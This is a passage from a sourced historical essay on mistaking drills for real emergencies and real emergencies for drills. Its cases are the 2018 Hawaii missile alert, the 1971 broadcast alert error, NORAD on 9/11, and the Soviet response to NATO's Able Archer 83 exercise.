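The officer refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, who had to rely on a written statement that the agency passed on. Wiley therefore would not vouch for the officer's account, but pointed out that he had correctly remembered hearing "this is not a drill". However, the FCC's final report stated as fact that the officer "believed that the missile threat was real", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The officer told the same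 newspaper that he had been "100 percent sure", in an interview quoted in *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.

He had a motive to say he believed the attack was real, since following his training would look better than choosing the wrong menu item. But he probably did believe it, because he remembered the recording accurately and state officials said he had earlier mistaken a tsunami drill and a fire drill for real events. When he was told to send a cancellation, he sat without responding until a colleague took over his mouse, which is consistent with either explanation.

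The distinction matters because a repair that stops a misclick may do nothing about a false belief. The investigators' main proposals fare very differently against the two:

| Proposed repair | Against a wrong click | Against an officer who believes the attack is real | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens for test and live alerts | Strong | None: he would choose the live screen | McGinnis |
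| A prompt that names the "real world" alert | Strong | None: he would confirm it | Oliveira |
| Approval by a second officer | Strong | Strong, if the second officer knows it is a drill | McGinnis |
| No "this is not a drill" in drill messages | None | Strong | Honolulu Star-Advertiser |
| A supervisor present at every drill | Some | Strong | Honolulu Star-Advertiser |
| A separate practice computer | Strong | Strong, while he has no live terminal | Oliveira |

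The practice computer looks like the best of these, but the people in this drill were also the crew on duty, so someone in the room had to keep access to the live system in case a real missile came.

McGinnis argued that a second signature would have prevented the alert, because nobody else in the room shared the officer's belief. That is right for this case, but a second signature would have helped less in November 1979, when a second officer would have been looking at the same simulated missiles.

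Oliveira wrote at length about the officer's record, including more than ten years of concern among his colleagues, and the agency fired the officer. The FCC put more weight on the organisation. Its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that neither the alert nor the slow correction would have happened with "reasonable safeguards". The two findings are compatible. Colleagues knew that the officer confused drills with real events, and the agency had left him able to warn the whole state on his own.

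Wiley also criticised the number of unannounced drills, which other emergency agencies keep for special circumstances. Unannounced drills train people better for surprise, but they remove the easiest protection against confusion, which is knowing beforehand that a drill is coming.

### Thirty-eight minutes to take it back

The officers learned what had happened when the alert sounded on their own phones, about a minute after it went out. The head of the agency had told the governor by 8:09, but the correction did not reach the public's phones and televisions until 8:45.

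At 8:12 the staff sent a cancellation, but this only stops equipment from repeating an alert. It does not withdraw messages already received or tell people that the danger is over. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20. The governor shared it at 8:24, and later explained that he had not known his Twitter password. Staff met at 8:27 to discuss a proper correction, and an official logged in to write one at 8:31.

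Oliveira blamed part of the delay on a mistaken belief that the agency needed to consult the federal disaster agency, FEMA. Civil Beat's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018) reports that staff later told a federal inspector general they had known they did not need permission, but thought it prudent to ask which type of message to use. Either way, consultation can account for only about five of the 38 minutes. About 19 minutes had passed before officials first tried to telephone FEMA at 8:26. Once they got through, everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds, and writing and issuing the correction took another 14 minutes.

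The underlying problem was that nobody had prepared a message for a false alarm, even though the agency's planners had already identified the need for an all-clear. The agency wrote a correction template afterwards, and the FCC recommended sending any correction over the same systems as the false alert.

Meanwhile the alert had spread without any human judgment. McGinnis told the senators that most broadcasters' equipment had relayed it within seconds, and that neither alert system lets a broadcaster or phone company question a message. Some stations did not relay it because they had not set their equipment to forward such alerts automatically. Officials treated that as a fault and were correcting it.

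Other people's reactions then seemed to confirm the threat. In the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing transcript, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), Representative Colleen Hanabusa recalled a television banner that said Pacific Command had confirmed the threat. Pacific Command actually knew there was no missile. Hanabusa also said that sirens went off at Pearl Harbor and workers drove off the base. More than 5,000 calls overwhelmed Oahu's emergency number, according to MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018).

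### The stations that disobeyed in 1971

Half a century earlier, a false national alert had passed through the hands of people at each station, and many of them stopped it.

The Emergency Broadcast System was meant to let the president address the country in a war. Every Saturday morning the National Warning Center, in the same mountain as NORAD, sent a test message to the teletype printers in newsrooms. On 20 February 1971, at 9:33 Eastern time, the operator sent a real alert by mistake. Ollig (2024), in *The Saturday morning emergency broadcast*, identifies the operator as Wayland Eberhardt. According to the encyclopedia article *Emergency Broadcast System*, the operator had three punched tapes: one for the test and two for actual emergencies. The tape the operator used ordered stations to stop their programmes at once and carried that day's genuine code word, "hatefulness".

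The message therefore passed the check meant to expose false ones. A code word proves only that the sender holds the code, so it cannot detect a message sent by mistake. NORAD's error-checking codes had the same limit.

Under the rules, every station should have obeyed the alert. Ollig names stations in Minnesota that did go off the air. According to the WTIC Alumni Site, the Connecticut station WTIC checked, found that the alert was a mistake and carried on broadcasting. Flawn Williams, who worked at a Chicago television station, told the Goethe-Institut that colleagues telephoned other stations and found that nobody had noticed the message. Some stations noticed that the teletype had rung three bells instead of ten, or checked whether neighbouring stations had stopped broadcasting, according to Daily Kos' *On This Date in 1971 America Braced for a Nuclear Attack*, a blog post and a weaker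 source than the others. These are recollections from single stations, and they do not show what proportion obeyed.

The doubters had a very good reason to suspect a mistake, because the alert came at the time of the usual weekly test. If a real alert were equally likely at any of the 10,080 minutes in a week, the chance that it would come within five minutes of the test was about one in a thousand. Someone could mix up the tapes only when sending the test, so an alert at test time was far more likely to be a mistake than one at another time.

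The same reasoning would have been dangerous in a war. An enemy who knew the schedule could have attacked on a Saturday morning, much as states have used exercises to hide attacks. Checking whether other stations have gone off the air is no more reliable, because if every station waits for another to do so, none will. The centre took about 40 minutes to send a cancellation with a valid code word, almost exactly as long as Hawaii took to correct its false alert in 2018.

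The FCC acted within days. It authorised the two big news agencies, AP and UPI, to check emergency messages with government officials, as the trade magazine Broadcasting (1971) reported. Officials also moved the real tapes away from the transmitting machine. A manual from the mid-1970s, *EBS Activation and Termination Procedures*, shows how far the repairs eventually went:

- Before transmitting a real alert, the operator received a reminder to check the tape.
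- While the teletype ran, the warning centre confirmed the message to AP and UPI over a separate telephone network.
- The weekly test contained no code words, and its text explained that a real alert would have them.
- Larger rehearsals used special test code words, which stood on the outside of a red envelope. The real ones were inside.
- The weekly test came at random times.

The telephone call was the most valuable of these, because it let the news agencies ask a person whether the message was intended. The random schedule removed the clue that had made stations suspicious in 1971. That would have helped in a real attack, but it would also have made stations more likely to believe another mistaken alert.

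There is still pressure to rehearse with real codes. After the Hawaii alert, the FCC set procedures for "live code" tests, in which local officials use the same alert codes and processes as in an emergency. According to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*, these tests are meant to make officials more proficient and teach the public how to respond. End-to-end testing has the same rationale and the same risk of confusion.

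### "Is this real world or exercise?"

On the morning of 11 September 2001, the danger was instead that staff would mistake a real emergency for a drill. The Northeast Air Defense Sector, the part of NORAD that guarded the airspace of New York and Washington, was days into an exercise called Vigilant Guardian. Just before 8:38, an air traffic controller in Boston telephoned to report a hijacked airliner and ask for fighters. Jeremy Powell, who took the call, asked whether this was "real world or exercise", and the controller answered that it was not an exercise.

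Powell had good reason to ask. Miles Kara, who worked on the official investigation and later published a detailed study of the sector's tapes, explains that during the exercise, staff in a simulation cell played outside bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control. An invented hijacking would therefore have arrived as a telephone call from air traffic control. Kara writes that the previous day's script had included a hijacked Cuban airliner with asylum seekers on board. Major Kevin Nasypany, who ran the operations floor, recalled in *9/11 Live*, a 2006 Vanity Fair article, that he had said aloud, "The hijack's not supposed to be for another hour."

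During the exercise, the sector used the call sign "Absence" instead of "Huntress", its call sign for real operations. Kara found that on 10 September an officer started to use the wrong one and corrected himself. Separate call signs are sensible because they mark every radio call, not only the first, as exercise or real. But they marked only the sector's own calls, so they didn't help it tell whether a call from outside was part of the exercise.

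General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, told the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, that adjusting from exercise to reality took about 30 seconds. Kara's *9-11: Training, Exercises, and War Games* says that staff dismissed the possibility of an exercise in seconds. The tapes support the shorter figure for the telephone exchange itself, and Eberhart's may allow for people higher up asking again whether the hijacking was real. Colonel Robert Marr, the sector's battle commander, also wanted confirmation that it was real before ordering pilots to their aircraft.

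Even the longer figure, thirty seconds, made no difference to the first plane. The military had about nine minutes' notice before the plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46, and the fighters from Massachusetts took off at 8:53. Had they left thirty seconds earlier, they would still have taken off more than five minutes after the crash, some 150 miles from New York. The military had no notice of the other three hijacked planes before they crashed, so the major delay was in communication between air traffic control and the military.

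The commission found that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because more people than usual were on duty. Marr was already at his post to prepare for it. Eberhart credited the exercise with extra staff and sharper attention. However, *9/11 Live* reports only a handful of people on the operations floor at 8:14, when the first hijacking began, though the call came 24 minutes later and more people were due for the exercise. The benefit is plausible but unmeasured, because nobody knows how fast the sector would have reacted without the exercise.

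Kara defends the commission's view, which he helped to form. He says the sector was not playing the exercise in the hours before the call. The last event had been a night-time drill in covering other sectors' airspace, and play was due to resume later that morning. He also reports facts that weaken this view. Staff had left the exercise's simulated radar feed switched on, according to his postscript on Vigilant Guardian, although the exercise team sent no invented events, or "inputs", that morning. The doubt also returned after the second plane hit. With the burning towers on television, someone on the tapes said, "I think this is a damn input, to be honest."

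That remark deserves more attention than Powell's question, which he put to someone who knew the answer and gave it at once. The later speaker had already heard that the hijacking was real, yet still found an exercise the more natural explanation for a second one. The aside did no damage because the sector kept treating the attacks as real. But it shows that one clear answer may not convince everyone in a room that has spent a week on simulated emergencies.

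### What experiments show about expectation and trust

People are more likely to miss things they don't expect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in *Nature* in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images, rather like airport baggage screeners. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one image in a hundred contained one, they missed 30 per cent. They had become used to answering "no" and did so too quickly.

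Two years later Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff ran a similar search but let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. The volunteers had often seen the target just after pressing the wrong key. A later study by Wolfe's group, with more realistic baggage images, found that allowing corrections helped much less. So people can correct hasty responses, but they fail to see some rare targets at all. A real missile attack is far rarer than one in a hundred, too rare for any laboratory to reproduce.

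Separately, repeated false alarms can lead people to ignore true ones, an effect known as "cry wolf". James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested this in 1995. Students worked at a demanding task while alarms sounded, and the experimenters varied the share of alarms that were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to that share, so if a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of all alarms. The rest responded to every alarm or to none. Matching works badly when people cannot tell true alarms from false ones, because someone who answers a quarter of the alarms will miss about three quarters of the true ones.

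On that pattern, officers who had seen 78 possible threats in 1979, none of them an attack, should have stopped responding altogether. They did not, because procedure obliged them to hold a conference each time, whatever they privately believed. The students had no such rule and nothing much at stake. (People can also trust automated advice too readily, but that usually takes a record of the advice being right.)

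Evidence from real warnings is mixed on whether false alarms weaken responses to later true ones. In a 2009 study of US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared places by the share of recent warnings that had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people. This is a correlation, though Simmons and Sutter controlled for many other differences between tornadoes. Also in 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published an analysis of almost 500 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of a possible collision. Nearly half were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to react to the true ones.

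The most likely reason for the difference is that controllers can see the aircraft on their own screens and often acted before the alert sounded, so they did not have to decide whether to trust it. Most people under a tornado warning cannot see the tornado, and nobody in Honolulu could have seen a missile. In a survey after the Hawaii alert, 28 per cent of respondents said they had believed it at first, 27 per cent said they had not, and the rest said they had been unsure. Hanabusa told the Star-Advertiser that people no longer had any confidence in the state's system but would believe an alert from Pacific Command.

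## Did Moscow take the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 for preparation for war?

The officers in Hawaii and at the air defence sector could ask someone whether the emergency was real. A state watching another state's exercise can also ask, but it has little reason to trust the answer, so it has to judge from what it can overhear and photograph. The most disputed case is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise of November 1983 in which staff officers rehearsed the step from conventional to nuclear war. During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed their aircraft. Some historians think Moscow came close to starting a nuclear war out of fear, and others think it took an ordinary precaution. The evidence fits a view between these two. Soviet commanders knew they were watching an exercise and guarded against the chance that it was cover for an attack, but nothing released so far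 shows that the political leaders expected one.

### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer came at the end of Autumn Forge, NATO's yearly series of autumn exercises. The series moved real troops and involved about 300,000 people by the Soviet defence minister's count, but Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchanged messages and no armies moved. In the exercise's scenario, as described by the historian Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany on 4 November with chemical weapons, and NATO turned to nuclear weapons on 9 November. Its first strikes did not stop the invasion. Commanders asked to use more weapons, received approval on the afternoon of 10 November and launched the next morning, according to the after-action report quoted in Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare*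 (2013). The exercise ended after these strikes.

NATO staffs ran a version of this exercise every year. A British intelligence report from March 1984 lists what was new in 1983. The State Department printed part of the report in its official history of the period. NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war, and headquarters sent more messages to the units below them. In earlier years the forces in the scenario had started at General Alert, but in 1983 NATO sent messages beforehand that moved them there in stages from normal readiness.

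The staged alert probably mattered most to an eavesdropper, because a real mobilisation would also move up through the alert stages. Forces that are suddenly at General Alert look like they are starting an exercise.

The National Security Archive found other departures from routine in declassified chronologies. Commanders shifted from their permanent war headquarters to an alternate one, and they consulted cells in Washington and London about releasing nuclear weapons. Reforger, an earlier exercise in the series, had also included an airlift that brought 19,000 US soldiers to Europe on 170 flights in radio silence. Soviet observers had no particular reason to treat the two exercises separately.

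Even later writers have had trouble telling what was simulated. Kaplan (2021), who had the documents, writes in *Apocalypse Averted* that US Strategic Air Command raised its nuclear alert to the highest level. British intelligence described the changes of alert as notional, so Kaplan apparently mistook part of the exercise for a real event.

The Warsaw Pact had several sources of intelligence on NATO. Gelii Batenin, who served on the Soviet General Staff, said after the Cold War that the Soviets monitored the hourly signal NATO used to verify its nuclear release circuits, and believed they would recognise an order to fire. Miles found an East German military summary of the exercise scenario, written beforehand, that included the chemical attack and the limited nuclear strikes. According to the summary, the escalation served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the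 world situation. The East German foreign intelligence service also had a spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp.

An intercept operator could establish that a release message had gone out on an exercise circuit, but could not rule out that a real one would follow. Batenin's confidence also depended on knowing what NATO's traffic looked like, and it is unclear how well Soviet listeners coped with that year's new formats. The National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise so that it would look like a rehearsal, but this could reassure only an observer who knew where these officials were.

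### RYaN and its list of signs

Soviet intelligence was already looking for preparations of this kind. Through a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", it tried to infer from many small signs, such as troop movements or changed communications, whether an attack was coming. This approach is called indicator-based warning. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, started the work in 1981 with secret speeches that the National Security Archive (2018) has published. He told KGB officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy".

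In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations in Western capitals a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to find out where government leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. They had to report on some matters at least every two weeks. Headquarters added that an attack would probably come in great secrecy, "under the guise of maneuvers, training, etc."

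Miles found a fuller list, dated November 1984, in the East German archives. It covered political, intelligence, civil defence and economic signs, including crowded car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls, embassies burning papers, museums closing to evacuate their collections and farmers slaughtering large numbers of livestock.

Each of these signs means little alone, so the method depends on combining them. Suppose an analyst initially gives an attack one chance in 10,000 and watches for three signs, each ten times as likely in a week when an enemy is preparing to attack as in an ordinary week. If all three appear and the analyst treats them as independent evidence, the odds of an attack rise a thousandfold and the probability reaches about one in eleven.

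A realistic rehearsal of nuclear release produces the three signs almost as reliably as real preparation does. If the analyst compares an attack with an exercise instead of with an ordinary week, the signs are almost no evidence of an attack, and its probability stays close to one in 10,000. Simulated data can defeat dual phenomenology in the same way.

Moscow expected an attack to come disguised as an exercise, so knowing that an exercise was under way did not rule one out. Soviet officers found this plausible because their own army had used exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. An analyst who thinks this way needs signs that an exercise would not produce, such as real warheads leaving their depots. The February list included missile depots, as well as blood banks and the clergy.

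### What did the computer calculate?

RYaN also had a computer model, and the two main accounts of it conflict. One is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers to the White House. It describes a program that the KGB developed in the mid-1970s and began using later that decade. The program held 40,000 weighted elements, chosen from the factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour force and currency reserves.

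The program set the combined military, economic and political power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale. The simplest formula that fits divides the weighted sum of the Soviet quantities by the same sum for the United States and multiplies by 100. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and preferred 70. At 40, they would have told the leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had dropped to 45.

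According to a partly censored passage in the board's report, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of its score falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had made any plan that depended on the score.

Miles disputes that any such system was ready. East German records describe RYaN in 1983 as a research project, run from a KGB institute, on using computers in intelligence analysis, and they show that its planners did not settle on a final list of 292 signs until 1986. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart Markus Wolf in October 1983 that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Miles has the better evidence on this point because these records date from the time, whereas the board hedged much of its description with "reportedly".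 The two accounts may also describe different programs under one name.

The dispute matters less for Able Archer than it may seem. A staff rehearsal does not change a country's labour force or currency reserves, so it would hardly have moved a score like the one the board described. The computer could at most have told Moscow that it was growing weaker. Any warning about that particular November had to come from officers with a list, and they were already at work. Kryuchkov told Wolf that same autumn that some KGB officers abroad were reporting every two weeks. (The planners' ambition, to have a machine weigh more reports than analysts could read in time, is also the attraction of today's AI tools for warning.)

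### How an order to find signs produces them

Suppose an officer has to watch for 20 signs, and each appears for innocent reasons in one fortnight out of ten. The officer will have about two signs to report per fortnight on average, and none in only about one fortnight in eight. To headquarters, these reports look like steady evidence, but their number depends on the length of the list rather than on what the enemy is doing.

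The officers' incentives made this worse. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35*, officers were rewarded for finding evidence of an attack and penalized for not finding it, even when they doubted the whole idea. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, recalled that stations had to pass on alarming information whether or not they believed it. His station ignored the requests until it realized Moscow was serious, and in the summer of 1983 it sent reports that he later thought might have fed the alarm. Headquarters could then use those reports to justify asking for more.

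By November, Soviet observers could have collected quite a few signs, all with harmless causes:

| What observers could detect in autumn 1983 | Actual cause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A surge in coded messages between London and Washington | British anger that US troops had invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, without notice | Foreign Policy Research Institute |
| Tighter security at US bases in Europe | The bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut | Foreign Policy Research Institute |
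| Transport aircraft flying to Europe in radio silence | The Reforger airlift | Kaplan |
| Messages that raised forces to General Alert in stages | Able Archer's new opening | State Department |
| Commanders moving to an alternate war headquarters | A rehearsed change of command post | National Security Archive |

The first two had nothing to do with the exercise. According to Gordievsky, the KGB noticed the security measures and telegraphed its stations on 8 or 9 November that US bases were on alert. Headquarters mentioned the Beirut bombing as one possible explanation and preparations for a first strike as another.

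Some people on the Soviet side saw this weakness. Wolf called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time" in his memoirs, and in a 1984 note he worried about "not getting deceived" by poor indicators. RYaN had no equivalent of the sensors that NORAD's officers consulted in 1979. Its nearest substitutes were the intercept operators on NATO's release circuits and Rupp in Brussels, who could say whether NATO was actually preparing for war. Rupp reported that he saw no sign that it was.

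### Armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland

The best evidence that anyone in the Soviet Union took Able Archer seriously comes from US intercepts of the Soviet air forces. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe in 1983, summarised them in a 1989 memo that the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces.

At 19:00 GMT on 2 November, the fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. They had orders to man their command posts around the clock and to keep one squadron in each regiment armed and ready to destroy "first-line enemy targets" at 30 minutes' notice. Perroots calculated that this meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to every regiment. One squadron, at Neuruppin, asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that its crews were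 loading weapons they had never loaded before.

A second report, dated 2 December, added that Marshal Kutakhov, the chief of the Soviet Air Forces, had put all units of the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland on an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The air forces facing central Europe had also stopped flying, presumably to keep their aircraft ready.

Journalists have slightly overstated what the memo reports. *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) describes fighter-bombers "loaded with nuclear bombs", and Kaplan also writes that crews loaded them. Perroots reported an order to prepare for nuclear use and his analysts' guess about the load at one base. The analysts may well have been right, but Perroots did not report that anyone had seen a nuclear bomb on an aircraft.

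The alert still went beyond routine, since the board found that such measures had previously appeared only in real crises. Its timing suggests some planning. Perroots dated the start of the exercise to the morning of 3 November, and the alert had begun the night before. Soviet commanders may have been reacting to NATO's preliminary messages, or they may have scheduled the alert to match an exercise they knew was coming. Scheduling it would have been a precaution against surprise, which they could have taken without being suddenly alarmed.

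US analysts drew a much stronger conclusion in a May 1984 intelligence estimate, calling the alert a "counterexercise" and arguing that Moscow would have alerted more than a few air units if it had thought an attack possible. The board objected in 1990 that the analysts never specified which other measures they would have expected to detect. Miles repeated the analysts' argument in War on the Rocks (2021) after the Perroots memo came out.

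US intelligence could also have missed a wider alert. It learned about Poland a month late, and it raised a warning condition over the flying ban only when the ban was about a week old. Perroots thought that analysts who insisted they would have noticed a real alert might be "whistling through the graveyard". He claimed that nobody had looked hard enough to rule out a wider alert, not that one had taken place.

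Viktor Yesin, who in 1983 worked on medium-range missiles at the headquarters of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in an interview that his and other nuclear forces also went on "combat alert" during the exercise and received updates on it every six to eight hours. He was sure that Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, was in the protected central command post at the exercise's climax. Yesin was speaking from memory more than twenty years later, but he had been there at the time, and he also insisted that his forces never came close to a launch.

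Both sides of the debate quote Yesin. Miles cites his remark that the officers knew NATO was conducting an exercise and not really planning a nuclear strike, but in the National Security Archive's version the sentence continues, "although of course we couldn’t fully eliminate the chance". The full sentence is probably the best short description of the Soviet military's attitude.

### Were the leaders afraid?

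Most accounts of a near war go back to Gordievsky, who escaped to Britain in 1985 and published his story a few years later. He wrote that during Able Archer, KGB headquarters thought the countdown to a first strike might have begun. The documents he smuggled out confirm that RYaN existed, but Miles points out that none of them links it to Able Archer, and no one has found the telegram about US bases in an archive. Perroots noted that Gordievsky had known nothing of the air alert and had never believed in the threat himself. Gordievsky's testimony is a later recollection of what the KGB told its stations, which is weak evidence of what the Politburo believed.

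The advisory board went further than Gordievsky could, concluding from hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried by Able Archer" and that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". But the board interviewed US and British officials, and itself recommended that someone talk to the Soviets. Its conclusion about the Soviet leaders is therefore something outsiders inferred six years later, partly from Gordievsky's information.

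The board's criticism of the 1984 analysts is stronger, because it does not depend on what the Politburo actually thought. The analysts had treated the talk of war as propaganda, as the CIA had already done in December 1983, when it wrote that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'", according to the National Security Archive. The board accepted that propaganda might have looked like the most likely explanation at the time, but argued that analysts should also weigh the harm of wrongly rejecting each of the others. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the Soviet fear is real, and ignoring a real fear would do a hundred times as much harm as indulging a false one. Policymakers should then act on the fear while still thinking it probably false.

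In July 1981 Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but did not want to start one, and was seeking enough superiority to "declare checkmate" without fighting. Miles quotes this as a sign of calm, but the record continues, "Maybe I am wrong." Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he had served who thought an attack might come without warning. Both accounts suggest that Andropov was afraid, but his fear was general, and the conversation took place two years before the exercise.

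The statement closest in time to Able Archer came eight days later, when Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister and a Politburo member, wrote in Pravda that NATO's exercises were "becoming increasingly difficult to distinguish" from a real deployment for aggression. The article is poor evidence of private fear, because Moscow was campaigning against new US missiles in Europe at the time. A confidential General Staff journal repeated the point in February 1984, which makes pure propaganda less likely. But both pieces were mainly complaints about the size and realism of NATO's manoeuvres as a whole.

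Miles cites the Politburo's records as evidence against a Soviet fear of imminent attack. Soviet doctrine required the Politburo's involvement in any pre-emptive strike, so such a fear ought to appear in those records, but the meetings on 15 and 24 November dealt mostly with domestic business. In September, by contrast, the Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner. The National Security Archive replies that Andropov, who was seriously ill, was governing from a hospital bed, and that the important conversations took place at his bedside. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits. The KGB's archives remain closed, and the East German files are biased. The historian Vojtech Mastny has pointed out that in late 1989 the security ministry's officers shredded many papers but spared those that made them look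 competent or peaceable.

Former Soviet officials mostly deny that there was a scare. Marshal Akhromeyev, the deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, called Gordievsky's claims "self-serving falsifications". But when a reporter asked him about Able Archer, he did not remember the name, and he volunteered that Autumn Forge and Reforger were NATO's most dangerous exercises. Some other officials may also have denied the scare because they did not know the exercise by that name. Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist, remembered "frightening situations" in 1983 but no sense of immediate threat, and suspected the KGB of exaggerating what it did not understand. Vitalii Kataev, a party defence official, did remember "a pre-wartime period", with night shifts at the Central Committee. These are also recollections, from men with reputations to protect, and they deserve the same caution as Gordievsky's.

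Miles's strongest point is that the alert ended on 9 November, the day NATO's script turned nuclear, when anyone who feared an attack under cover of the exercise would have been most afraid. But the date is uncertain. Kaplan writes that the alert continued until the exercise was over, and Perroots wrote that satellite or aircraft photographs from about 9 November still showed fully armed fighters at a base in East Germany.

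Even the earlier date has a second explanation. Rupp later said that his handlers contacted him urgently on 9 November to ask whether NATO was about to attack, and that he told them it was not. If that is true, the alert may have ended because of his answer. Rupp is the only source for this account, which reflects well on him.

Overall, the evidence suggests that Soviet leaders were not close to launching a strike. Even the National Security Archive, Miles's main opponent in this dispute, accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. But the week was not necessarily safe, because a squadron in East Germany was armed and at 30 minutes' notice. An accident there could have happened even if staff officers in Moscow were fairly sure that NATO was only practising and no one in the Politburo was afraid.

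In 2025 the State Department removed the Perroots memo and the papers around it, 15 pages in all, from the online edition of its history, after courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release its own copy. The National Security Archive reposted them that November, along with a CIA study of Soviet nuclear doctrine that had not been public before. The study described Soviet doctrine as having "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". It acknowledged uncertainty about how far the war scare was a real fear and how far different parts of the Soviet security services had created or used it for their own ends.

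### Perroots decides to wait

On the morning of 5 November, Perroots read the first report on East Germany and took it to General Billy Minter, the commander of US Air Forces in Europe. He told Minter the unusual activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should increase the readiness of their real forces. Perroots advised watching carefully because there was "insufficient evidence" for a real alert.

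Perroots knew then that one Soviet air force had armed some of its aircraft, and he had his analysts' guess about Neuruppin. He did not know about Poland, the order to prepare nuclear weapons, the flying ban or RYaN. Gordievsky later reported that analysts in Moscow had predicted that a Western attack would come from a NATO alert stage called State Orange. On 5 November US forces were simulating State Orange, and bases including Perroots's own at Ramstein were practising getting combat aircraft ready. A real alert would have turned the simulation into what Moscow's analysts expected to see before an attack.

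Perroots had to weigh two risks. If a Soviet attack was coming anyway, waiting would leave US aircraft exposed. If the Soviets feared an attack, a US alert might frighten them into striking first. Suppose either mistake would end in nuclear war, and Perroots put the chance of a planned Soviet attack at one in a thousand. Waiting was then right if a US alert had more than about a one in a thousand chance of provoking an attack.

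Perroots learned afterwards of nuclear preparations in Poland, which made an attack look more likely but also made the Soviets look more frightened. This may be why he never claimed that he would have given the same advice with full knowledge. He wrote in 1989 that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given", and that nobody could say how close to war the two sides had come, "or even if that was a possibility at all".

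Others have been more definite than he was. Kaplan credits him with interpreting the Soviet moves correctly and stopping Minter, who "was about to respond in the usual way", but in the memo Minter only asks a question. The board called the decision "fortuitous if ill-informed", and two CIA officials who commented on the memo described his position as a correct judgment for the wrong reasons. That seems a little harsh. He guessed correctly that the Soviets were reacting to the exercise, and he declined to act on thin evidence. He was also free to wait, unlike the SAC duty officer of June 1980, who had to alert the bombers. The CIA officials worried that another officer in the same position might recommend an alert.

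Perroots spent the next six months pressing colleagues to take the episode seriously. By spring 1984 some officials in Washington wanted to warn Moscow before future nuclear exercises. Perroots himself suggested moving Able Archer away from 7 November, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. The Soviet flying ban had begun on a Wednesday night and continued through two weekdays, a weekend and the holiday, so for nearly a week the lack of flights over East Germany had an innocent explanation.

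## How do states signal that a manoeuvre is only an exercise, and when is the signal false?

By the end of the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had signed two agreements to tell each other in advance about missile launches and some exercises. Both are still in force. Advance notice works fairly well for missile tests, because the receiving state can compare the notice with its own radar tracks within minutes. It works much less well for exercises, because an army that has assembled to practise can attack from the same positions, as Egypt did in October 1973 and Russia did in February 2022.

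### Who must announce what

Under the launch agreement of 31 May 1988, Washington and Moscow notify each other at least 24 hours before any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. It stays valid for four days, so a launch can be delayed within that time without a new notice, as Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a Pacific Forum study of launch notices. The notices pass between Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in the two capitals, which the governments agreed to set up in 1987.

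The exercise agreement followed in September 1989. The US Department of Defense's text, *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, requires 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers in each calendar year. A state that holds three such exercises must give notice of only one, and it need not describe the scenario. Neither agreement would have covered a command-post exercise like Able Archer 83.

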